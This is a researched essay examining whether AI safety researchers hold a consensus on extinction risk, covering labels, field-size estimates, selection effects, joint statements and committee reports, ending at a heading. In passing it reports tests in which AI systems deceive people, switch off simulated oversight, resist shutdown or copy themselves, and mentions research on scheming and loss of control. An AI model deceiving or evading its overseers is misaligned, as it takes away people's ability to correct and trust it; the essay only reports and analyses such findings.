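Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 60 accept only the serious-risk claim, 10 accept the near-certainty claim, and 30 accept neither. A reporter who counts 70 doomers and then says that doomers expect everyone to die makes the near-certainty claim appear to have 70 supporters instead of 10. A politician who attributes the views of the most pessimistic 10 to all 70 can dismiss the other 60 as extremists without answering their arguments.

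*AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, describes a “godlike, superintelligent, ungovernable entity” that could kill or enslave everyone. “These are the AI safety people,” it continues, and it counts Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them. Both men do fear extinction, but the essay gives the impression that everyone in AI safety shares this vision, when many in the field work on keeping today's systems reliable. The White House memo errs in the opposite direction. It treats Amodei as the embodiment of doom, which makes his 25 per cent estimate look like the far end of opinion, even though he is racing to build the technology.

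Opponents can inflate their own side in the same way. *What's in a name*, a forum discussion of the terms “AI optimist” and “AI pessimist”, reproduces a Facebook post in which Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern machine learning, wrote of a “heretofore silent majority of AI scientists and engineers”. He included people who “do not believe in AI extinction scenarios” *or* who believe that humans have the power to make AI safe. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent could easily hold the second belief, and if she also shared LeCun's view of how to make AI safe, he could count her against the doomers while Wennerberg counted her among the prophets. LeCun gave no figures in that passage, and a majority that combines these two groups couldn't show how many people reject the serious-risk claim.

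### How the people given the label responded

MIT Technology Review's interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance are the best record of how prominent holders of these views responded to being called doomers. The feature loosely defines doomers as people who believe that AI could become so capable that it would be very bad for humanity, and it concedes that many of them would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. By that definition, anyone who accepts the serious-risk claim is a doomer. The interviews show what these people dislike about the word, but a journalist picked them for their prominence, so their answers can't establish what the typical researcher thinks.

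Several interviewees objected to the idea that their case depends on AGI arriving soon. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a book on controlling AI, said it “isn't about imminence”. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be hugely important and would need many people working on it now. Most interviewees said their estimates of when dangerous systems would arrive had moved slightly later over the previous year, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said he was thankful for the extra time.

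None of this reads like the disappointment at a failed prophecy that Sacks's remark suggests. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario has AI wiping out humanity, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan “deranged and/or dishonest”. Hinton, who was calmer, said the biggest change in recent years was that people who are “hard to dismiss” now call AI dangerous, and he gave Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as an example. Hinton and Schmidt had recently met Shanghai's party secretary to make sure he understood the danger.

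The relief about timelines didn't last. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* predicted that an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would arrive in 2027. This prediction undercuts the claim that GPT-5 had refuted the idea of imminent AGI, but it doesn't show that the group is right about extinction.

### Better words

Some people in the field would drop “doomer” altogether because they think it turns a belief into an identity. A researcher who lowers her estimate from 60 per cent to 20 after a good experimental result has changed her mind about a fact, but if she is known as a doomer, she has also left a side and may lose friends over it. The p(doom) figure has started to become a sign of identity too, and AISafety.info reports the criticism that professing a high one marks the speaker as a member of a particular social group. Few people called themselves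 doomers before others called them that, and in most other fields a label that outsiders apply and members reject would count as rude.

Yet people need some name for a movement that has a political programme and raises money for it. Some researchers in Berkeley use “doomer” among themselves without malice, as shorthand for the cluster of beliefs associated with MIRI, and no other short word has that meaning. “AI pessimist” is politer, but it would include Bender and Hanna, who are gloomy about AI and scornful of extinction scenarios. Phrases such as “people who put extinction above 80 per cent” are accurate but too long for headlines. The case for “doomer” would be strong if people used it only for those who are nearly certain of disaster. But when a White House memo and a national magazine can apply the language of doom to anyone from Amodei to Soares, the word no longer identifies that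 group, and writers who mean MIRI are clearer if they name it.

“AI safety” was once the pessimists' own name for their cause. Yudkowsky came to reject it, complaining that it now meant short-term topics that are easy to publish and to fund. He promoted “AI notkilleveryoneism” instead, a more specific term that few people have been willing to use. His complaint has some force. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a 2026 essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, includes “the difference between AI safety and AI doom” in its subtitle. Huang calls AI safety “paramount”. Hong reports that in September 2026 Nvidia released an Open Agent Safety Platform, which confines AI agents to isolated environments and cuts them off within milliseconds if they try to leave.

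## Who counts as an AI safety researcher

The Nvidia engineers who build software to cut off a runaway agent work on AI safety in the ordinary sense. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that would include them, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find the definition appealing but at odds with how many people in the field think and talk. It would include both someone who tests hiring software for racial bias and someone at MIRI who expects extinction. The percentage of AI safety researchers who hold a given view depends on whether both are counted.

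### Five boundaries

The narrowest definition includes only people who work to prevent an existential catastrophe. Nearly all of them will accept the serious-risk claim, since few people spend a career on a danger they think is negligible. A consensus on that claim among them is therefore to be expected. But their choice of career doesn't show whether they think catastrophe is likely.

Members of alignment teams at AI companies usually take the danger seriously, but someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has a strong reason not to help a company build it. Samin, a critic of Anthropic whose views are close to MIRI's, tells people who care about safety not to work there. If they follow that advice, a smaller share of Anthropic's safety staff than of the field as a whole will accept the near-certainty claim.

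University researchers who work on robustness and reliability might spend years making an image classifier handle blurred photographs without forming an opinion about superintelligence. Governance researchers are harder to classify. Some came through fellowships set up by people worried about extinction and probably share that worry, while others, such as a lawyer who drafts liability rules for medical software, may not have thought about it.

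AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and many of them object to the attention extinction gets. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes their "distraction argument" that speculative disasters draw talent, money and attention away from people AI already harms. Someone who accepts this argument can agree that extinction is possible and still reject the serious-risk claim.

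The level of agreement can depend heavily on who counts as an AI safety researcher. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people who work on existential catastrophe accept the serious-risk claim, and so do 2,700 of 9,000 robustness specialists. Agreement is 90 per cent if only the first group counts, but 36 per cent if both do.

### The size of the field

The most recent estimate of the size of the whole field, from 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other work. Two half-time researchers count as one. The person who made the estimate reports it in a forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, whose title refers to an earlier estimate from 2022. They listed organisations, looked at their staff pages and research, and guessed the numbers.

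The count probably misses many people. It wouldn't include a university researcher who divides her time between safety and ordinary work on language models, and the person who compiled it suspected in 2024 that safety work in universities had grown faster than the new organisations had. One reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the technical count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

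A newer, narrower count comes from Olson (2026), who wrote in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

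Counting paper authors gives a much larger field. *Mind the Gap* covers papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected with keyword lists and then a language model.

| People counted | Number |
|---|---|
| full-time safety staff at four AI companies, March 2026 | about 373 |
| technical safety researchers, 2025 | about 600 |
| governance and other non-technical staff, 2025 | about 500 |
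| authors of two or more conference papers, all on safety | 1,233 |
| all authors whose conference papers were on safety only | 9,634 |
| all authors whose conference papers were on ethics only | 7,264 |

These groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Most of the 9,634 people wrote only one safety paper in the period, perhaps often as students or as one of many coauthors. Whether they count as "AI safety researchers" is a matter of judgment, but a survey that invited all 9,634 would get responses mostly from people who have published on the subject once.

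The field also has many newcomers. Its training fellowships expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than the whole field had in 2025. Some of them will attend two programmes and others will leave, but even a survey from three years ago covers a rather different group of people.

### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested whether AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large academic databases and followed citations from 11 influential papers to find more. They screened nearly 2,800 candidates, kept 383, and sorted those by the kind of risk each addressed.

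The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data used to train a classifier. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", covered machines that rewrite their own code, tamper with their reward signal or resist correction. Some papers in this group discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field closely resembles older safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power, and they worry that presenting it as a campaign against extinction drives away people who could help.

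Their search favoured this result to some extent. It looked for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" matches a lot of work on noisy data, though they excluded papers that gave no safety motive. They also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many of the most worried researchers publish, and the search ended in November 2023. They acknowledge these gaps.

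*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) fills some gaps in the earlier sample. It added 1,397 papers, many from places where researchers worried about catastrophe work, including MIRI, Redwood Research and Anthropic, for a total of 1,780 papers up to July 2025. The most common concern was now faulty design and evaluation, such as poor modelling choices and misleading benchmarks. Vocabulary about catastrophic risk distinguished the safety papers from 1,770 papers on AI ethics, which rarely used it. Catastrophe is therefore a distinctive interest of the field but not its main topic. The study can't show what percentage of the papers are about catastrophe, because its broad categories mix extinction with lesser harms, and one of the two authors assigned them using only titles and abstracts.

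Readers also can't tell what an author believes from a paper's topic. A researcher may study how a language model stores facts because she fears an AI takeover, and never mention that fear in an abstract. The two reviews are good evidence against equating AI safety with work on extinction, but they don't show how many safety researchers fear extinction.

### Groups inside the field

aog, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, thinks two "intellectual scenes" have the most influence on people who worry about AI. One contains MIRI, Pause AI and similar campaigns, and its members have a high p(doom) and want to stop or pause development. The other contains Redwood Research, METR (which tests what AI systems can do) and Constellation, a hub for safety researchers. Its members work on practical safety techniques and cooperate with AI companies to make the best of the path they are on. aog adds that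 people within each scene disagree about many important questions.

MIRI supplies much of the first scene's theory. Its staff also study how a halt might work, and in *Import AI 421* Clark describes a paper by MIRI researchers on the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. Advocates of a pause need not share MIRI's near-certainty of catastrophe, though some share its low opinion of the companies. Samin writes that Anthropic "is not our friend". He grants that some people there do very useful safety work, but considers it useful mostly because it confirms MIRI-style predictions.

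The second scene overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in that movement, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. People in this network can be very worried without being sure of disaster. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, for example, puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at 35 per cent. The respondents to a 2026 summit survey came largely from this network, and one critic guessed that it does about 30 per cent of the field's thinking.

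aog put Anthropic in the second scene too, and readers objected. One replied that Google DeepMind's safety staff resemble the Redwood group at least as closely, and that Anthropic as a whole doesn't give much credence to the risk of misaligned AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described opinion inside the company as ranging from very pessimistic to optimistic, with an average close to an even spread over the possibilities. That is compatible with Dario Amodei's 25 per cent. It is also a reason not to treat any one employee's estimate as the company's.

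Academic machine learning researchers were late to take AI safety seriously. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who are also academics, consider existential risk a legitimate subject but don't want belief in it to be a requirement for joining the field. Their view is probably common among academics.

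A smaller and less well-defined group studies what happens when many AI systems interact, or when damage builds up through markets and governments. The 2026 literature study found work on agents that collude or pursue conflicting goals, and on "accumulative" risks, in which no single machine seizes power. A researcher with this outlook could expect disempowerment and still think it unlikely that one superintelligence will kill everyone. She would seem optimistic if she were asked only about the near-certainty claim.

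Whether someone counts as a safety researcher sometimes depends on their opinions. aog's post praised Epoch, a research group whose members tended to expect slower progress and to be optimistic about alignment. One reader complained about their forecasts, then said that Epoch's researchers "are not now a safety org if they ever were". There may be good reasons not to classify Epoch as a safety organization. But if people are excluded from the field for being too hopeful, agreement among those who remain is partly a result of that exclusion.

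### How worry selects researchers

Even without such gatekeeping, a field can come to hold a view that is rare in the profession it draws on. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, and 100 of them are very worried about catastrophe. One in ten of the worried moves into safety work, but only one in a hundred of the rest:

- worried entrants: 100 × 10% = 10;
- other entrants: 900 × 1% = 9.

The new field has 19 members, and 10 of them (53 per cent) are very worried. A view that 10 per cent of the profession holds has become the majority view among safety researchers without anyone learning anything or changing their mind.

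The same sum is easier to vary in terms of odds:

odds among entrants = odds in the profession × (entry rate of the worried ÷ entry rate of the rest)

If 10 per cent of the profession were worried and entered the field at ten times the rate of the others, the odds that a researcher in the field was worried would be 1/9 × 10 = 10/9, or about 53 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the profession were worried, the same difference in entry rates would make them 34 per cent of the field. Hiring can add a second round of selection. Transformer reports that MATS, a leading training programme, is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, and employers in the field often want evidence that an applicant shares their mission. In the first example, if worried entrants were twice as likely as the others to get a permanent job, the odds would double to 20/9 and their share would rise to 69 per cent.

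These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation shows that a majority of worried researchers in the field is weak evidence that they are right, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### The reply from expertise

Safety researchers have a good answer to the objection that their field attracts people who already fear catastrophe, which is that experts in every field chose their subject. Virologists may worry about pandemics more than other biologists do, but that may be because they know more, and few people would dismiss their views because they chose to study viruses. Critics instead compare the field with theology, where most experts believe in God but most of them already believed before they began their studies.

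Both processes can operate at once. Suppose four of the nine unworried entrants study the arguments and become convinced. The field is now 14 to 5, or 74 per cent worried, and a survey can't distinguish the ten who arrived with the belief from the four who acquired it. A link between familiarity with the subject and concern about it among AI researchers at large would also fit either explanation. Separating the two would take records of what people thought when they entered and what they thought years later. The records would need to include people who left, because someone reassured by the evidence has less reason to stay and may be missing from any later survey.

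Evidence on recruitment suggests that many people formed the belief before they entered the field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and only then chooses a career. She may still hold the belief after learning more, but she didn't form it from professional knowledge.

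AI safety recruits from people who are already worried. This selection helps explain why safety researchers take the danger seriously, but it explains less about where they disagree. Many of them still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, which is some evidence that long study doesn't reliably lead to near-certainty.

### Deference and shared networks

Opinions can also spread after people have joined. Ahmed and colleagues describe a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, connected through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A member of this community, aog, finds views on AGI "suspiciously correlated", as if they came more from social networks and popular writing than from independent reasoning. Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of conversations with safety researchers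 that included nobody from MIRI, said that one of the field's mistakes was too little independent thought.

According to Transformer's article, safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends, funders and sometimes homes. The article quotes a group of researchers who fear that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own ends, could repeat the mistakes of 1970s experiments on ape language. Most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI might be near, which may make them too quick to see rogue behaviour.

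Statisticians have a way to express what this costs. If *n* people make estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. With 100 researchers and a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about nine. With 1,000 researchers it is still just under ten. The 0.1 is an assumption, and only shared errors count against the group, since people who agree because they have all seen the same good evidence aren't making a mistake. But if errors in the field are correlated at all, adding more people from the same network soon stops adding much information.

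Insiders defend the closeness mainly by citing speed and trust. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to work with someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they were busy.

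aog's own remedy is more scenes, not fewer. People with a shared outlook can develop an unusual idea without having to defend its premises to every outsider, which is roughly how worry about superintelligence survived the years when academics ignored it. One reader was unpersuaded by the original complaint, and replied that the charge of correlated opinion "seems difficult to disprove".

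## What a consensus would require, and what joint statements show

Anyone who says there is a consensus on superintelligence has to show that researchers agree and that knowledge is the most likely reason they do. Agreement alone isn't enough, because researchers who had copied one another would look the same from outside. Campaigners often try to show that researchers agree by citing a joint statement signed by famous scientists, so the statement's exact wording matters.

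### Group, proposition and level

A consensus is agreement by a large majority of a defined group on a stated proposition. Nobody can check a claim of consensus that leaves out any of these three parts. "Experts agree that AI could be catastrophic" leaves out all three. The experts might be the 1,100 or so people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025, or the many thousands who have published a paper on it. "Could be catastrophic" covers views ranging from mild worry to MIRI's position, and "agree" might mean 60 per cent of the group or 95 per cent.

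How large the majority must be is partly a matter of taste. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker allows no dissent. Boaz Miller rejects this in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), since a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS and hardly anyone thinks the question is open. He imagines 100 people who are each 95 per cent likely to accept a claim. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 accept it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97 per cent. By most people's standards, nine in ten AI safety researchers would be a consensus and 55 per cent wouldn't. For anything in between, giving the percentage is more useful than arguing about the word.

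A median estimate doesn't show what percentage of researchers think catastrophe is likely. Suppose everyone in one group puts the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 15 per cent, with a median of 10. In another group of 100 people, 45 answer 1 per cent, ten answer 10 and 45 answer 90. The median is again 10, but the first group has a consensus that catastrophe is unlikely, while nearly half of the second group think it is likely.

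A lack of public dissent isn't reliable evidence of agreement either. In 1956 leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses when they drafted a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. According to Miller, they feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists appeared divided, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

People can also hide a disagreement in the wording of a text they all approve. Delegates to the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo settled on a document that let them act as if they agreed, because each side could interpret key terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" in its own way.

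Miller doesn't require every member of a group to believe its position. On his account, scientists reach a consensus when they jointly accept a claim, which means taking it for granted in their shared work. For example, many eighteenth-century scientists reasoned about heat as a fluid called caloric, though only some thought the fluid was real. This account may describe science well, but it doesn't suit questions about p(doom) well, because people who ask about a consensus on extinction usually want to know what individual researchers believe. Surveys measure belief more directly, but Miller, following the philosopher Steve Fuller, points out that respondents may understand a question differently and that rewording it can change how much they seem to agree.

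### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Tucker, in *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), calls consensus neither sufficient nor necessary for presuming that people know what they believe. Miller's answer is that an outsider may infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge explains it better than luck, shared bias or convenience would. He gives three conditions, each of which a field can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

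- the people who agree share standards of evidence and a basic description of what they are studying;
- varied lines of evidence all seem to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that doesn't;
- the people who agree are socially diverse, with different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

The history of stomach ulcers shows how researchers in a field can agree and be wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists blamed ulcers on excess acid. A prominent researcher had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little interest in a cure that patients would need only once. These pressures were largely independent, but they all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with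 antibiotics to support the bacterial theory.

Miller argues for diversity with a hypothetical example. Good studies of several kinds all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but then a reader learns that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The studies haven't changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation for their agreement.

AI safety meets these conditions unevenly. Its vocabulary is unsettled, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers define even "alignment" in incompatible ways. The evidence is of at least two kinds: theoretical arguments about machines that pursue goals, and laboratory tests in which present systems deceive people or switch off simulated oversight. Both give grounds for worry, though what the tests show is far from extinction. The field is probably weakest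 on diversity, because so many safety researchers share funders, forums and friends. Agreement from outside that network should therefore count for more, and Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in mainstream machine learning, have provided some. The same test applies to optimists, because if researchers whose employers sell AI all agreed that the risk was small, their agreement would look rather like the tobacco case.

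### The comparison with climate science

Climate science is the obvious comparison. SpaceDaily reported that the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. More than nine in ten publishing climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, so the group, the proposition and the level of agreement are all clear. The agreement also fits Miller's conditions well. Different specialists, using different methods, study thermometer records, satellite measurements, ice cores and the physics of carbon dioxide, and their findings support the same conclusion.

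Climate scientists can start a model in 1900 and compare its output with the temperatures measured since. AI catastrophe would be a new kind of event, so researchers have no comparable record for checking their forecasts. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to revise the theory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026, second edition) describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers could still reach a consensus about an unprecedented event, but it would rest more on argument than on measurement, and a shared mistake would be harder to catch.

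The comparison with climate science is also unfair to AI researchers if it compares agreement on an easy question with agreement on a hard one. Climate scientists' well-known consensus is about the cause of warming that instruments have already recorded, and it doesn't include a forecast that warming will probably end civilization. The closest AI equivalent would be something like "present systems sometimes evade their overseers in tests", which official panels now report as a finding. Researchers can disagree about extinction and still widely agree about what the experiments have found.

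### The 2023 sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 an American non-profit published a single sentence about extinction, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It has three parts, and each commits a signatory to rather little:

| Words | What a signatory accepts | What a signatory can still believe |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" | the risk is above zero and people can reduce it | that it is 1 per cent or 90, and that it comes from superintelligence or from terrorists with AI tools |
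| "should be a global priority" | the world ought to put serious effort into it | that the right effort is more research, stricter rules or a complete ban |
| "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | it belongs in the same class as these dangers | that, like them, it will probably never kill everyone |

This is the serious-risk claim almost word for word. A signatory needn't accept any of the other three claims. Few people who want governments to prevent nuclear war think one is more likely than not. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths, which is enough to make a danger a priority.

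The organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement on a forum for effective altruists, they said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without embarrassment. Trying to change the debate is a reasonable use of a statement, but it is different from measuring opinion.

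The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. They sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", neither of which is specific to AI safety researchers. The second group included Bill Gates, a congressman and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

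The signatories also differed in outlook. Dario Amodei, who later put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent, signed while running a company that builds AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed too, though she later co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, which objects to presenting the field as an effort to prevent extinction.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun didn't sign. He believes the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), so he would have found even the statement's first few words hard to accept. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, and the organisers said that no Meta executives had signed. We can only guess whether the executives shared his opinion or had commercial reasons for not signing.

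### From signatures to beliefs

Hundreds of experts signing a joint statement doesn't show that experts expect extinction, even if every signatory was sincere. People can think a danger deserves attention and also think that others exaggerate it. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for the profession, but some experts clearly do hold both opinions.

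The statement would not show a consensus even if it had said "AI will probably kill everyone", because a list of signatures doesn't show what share of researchers signed. If 500 AI safety researchers had signed, they would be half of a field of 1,000 but 5 per cent of a field of 10,000. Some of the people who didn't sign would have disagreed, but others would dislike petitions or never have heard of this one, and the list doesn't show how many were in each group.

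The list of signatories does at least show that in 2023 many leading AI scientists publicly accepted that the risk of extinction deserves high priority. Even without knowing what share of researchers agree, this is good evidence against the idea that only a fringe of campaigners takes the danger seriously.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would end only when two conditions hold. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely" and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the project.

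The first condition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. Signatories need only believe that scientists don't yet agree it would be safe, which is much easier to believe than that scientists agree it would be deadly. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can therefore sign, and so can someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and finds that too high. The condition also doesn't define which scientists, or how many, would make up a "broad scientific consensus", and "safely" could mean a one-in-a-million chance of disaster or one in a hundred.

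The second condition is unrelated to extinction, so a trade unionist who expects superintelligence to be perfectly obedient but to put everyone out of work could sign because of that condition alone. The institute's introduction to the text lists economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties among the concerns, and ends the list with "even potential human extinction". Signing the statement is consistent with the serious-risk claim but doesn't strictly require accepting it, and the statement supports none of the stronger claims.

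Even people who signed the statement read it differently. Russell said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A scientist who had also signed described it in Asia Times as a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". As with the Cairo document, there is agreement on the words but not on what they mean. Both readings are defensible, because the prohibition would end if a condition were met, and whether that makes it a safety requirement or a ban depends on whether the reader expects developers to meet the condition.

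The institute's website showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a campaign group's copy of the petition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell among the signatories, along with a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and an adviser to the Pope. The headline of Bloomberg's report, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), names the prince before Hinton. The total indicates broad public support, but it can't show what AI safety researchers think because it is more than sixty times their estimated full-time workforce.

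Hardin's announcement doesn't list any of the three company heads who signed in 2023. Their absence is unsurprising, since many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, and it doesn't show that the three now reject the serious-risk claim. A safety researcher at a non-profit might also refuse to sign, for example because she thinks a ban is unenforceable, and still be more pessimistic than many who signed.

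Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that 95 per cent of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The 95 per cent figure seems to come from a poll in which 5 per cent of Americans supported the present, unregulated development of AI, so it would include anyone who gave another answer or none. There was no poll behind the claim about experts.

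### Reports by committee

People who sign statements like these already agree, while official reports bring together people who may not and record what they can all tolerate. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to work on the text by Song and colleagues. A committee had drafted it from existing research agendas and revised it several times after participants commented. The contributors included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all in their individual capacities.

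They could cooperate because the text covers what to study and leaves out policy. A researcher who thinks machines will never escape human control can still want better ways to measure whether they might. Although their title includes the word "consensus", Song and colleagues report a "lack of expert consensus" on how likely such an escape is. They quote the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, according to which some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

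*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the report's second edition, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts "give credence to" outcomes in which humanity is marginalised or extinct. Others find such outcomes implausible, because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement comes from different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

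"Give credence to" is weaker than "expect", and "some" doesn't specify how many people. The first edition's summary mentioned experts who consider loss of control likely, and the new one doesn't. That omission isn't evidence that the most worried experts changed their minds. The new summary sets no time limit, and it contrasts people who find the scenarios implausible with people who find them "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, a phrase that covers both a 2 per cent estimate and a 90 per cent one. It describes part of the profession as believing something close to the serious-risk claim, and it doesn't endorse any of the other claims.

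The contributors had very different opinions. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for his doubts about superintelligence scenarios. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any individual in the writing and advisory groups. The only belief attributed to all contributors in the introduction is that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI. The names on the report are therefore no evidence that the other contributors share Hinton's fears or Narayanan's doubts.

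Part of the report is already out of date. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the authors judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. Leading systems now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more. This progress should narrow the disagreement about what AI systems will be able to do, but it resolves much less of the disagreement about how they will behave or how carefully people will deploy them.

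Two later texts, both from July 2026, express more alarm about present systems. The second Singapore text, by Bengio and colleagues, mentions "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. Its section on loss of control omits the earlier sentence about the lack of expert consensus but doesn't say that one has formed. The agreement it reports is about research priorities. Bengio and colleagues describe the experiments on shutdown resistance and self-copying as early evidence about particular abilities, and they don't think current systems could cause a full loss of control.

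The other text comes from the body meant to resemble the climate panel. It has 40 members, is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and must document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and the gap between AI's abilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point.

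That is a strong warning from a group in which specialists in AI safety are a minority. But "may" doesn't specify a probability, the first example of a catastrophe is malicious use by novices, and "catastrophic" includes disasters from which humanity would recover. The panel's agreement therefore supports the part of the serious-risk claim that says the danger deserves urgent attention, but doesn't establish that the danger is existential. The panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

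## Surveys of AI safety researchers

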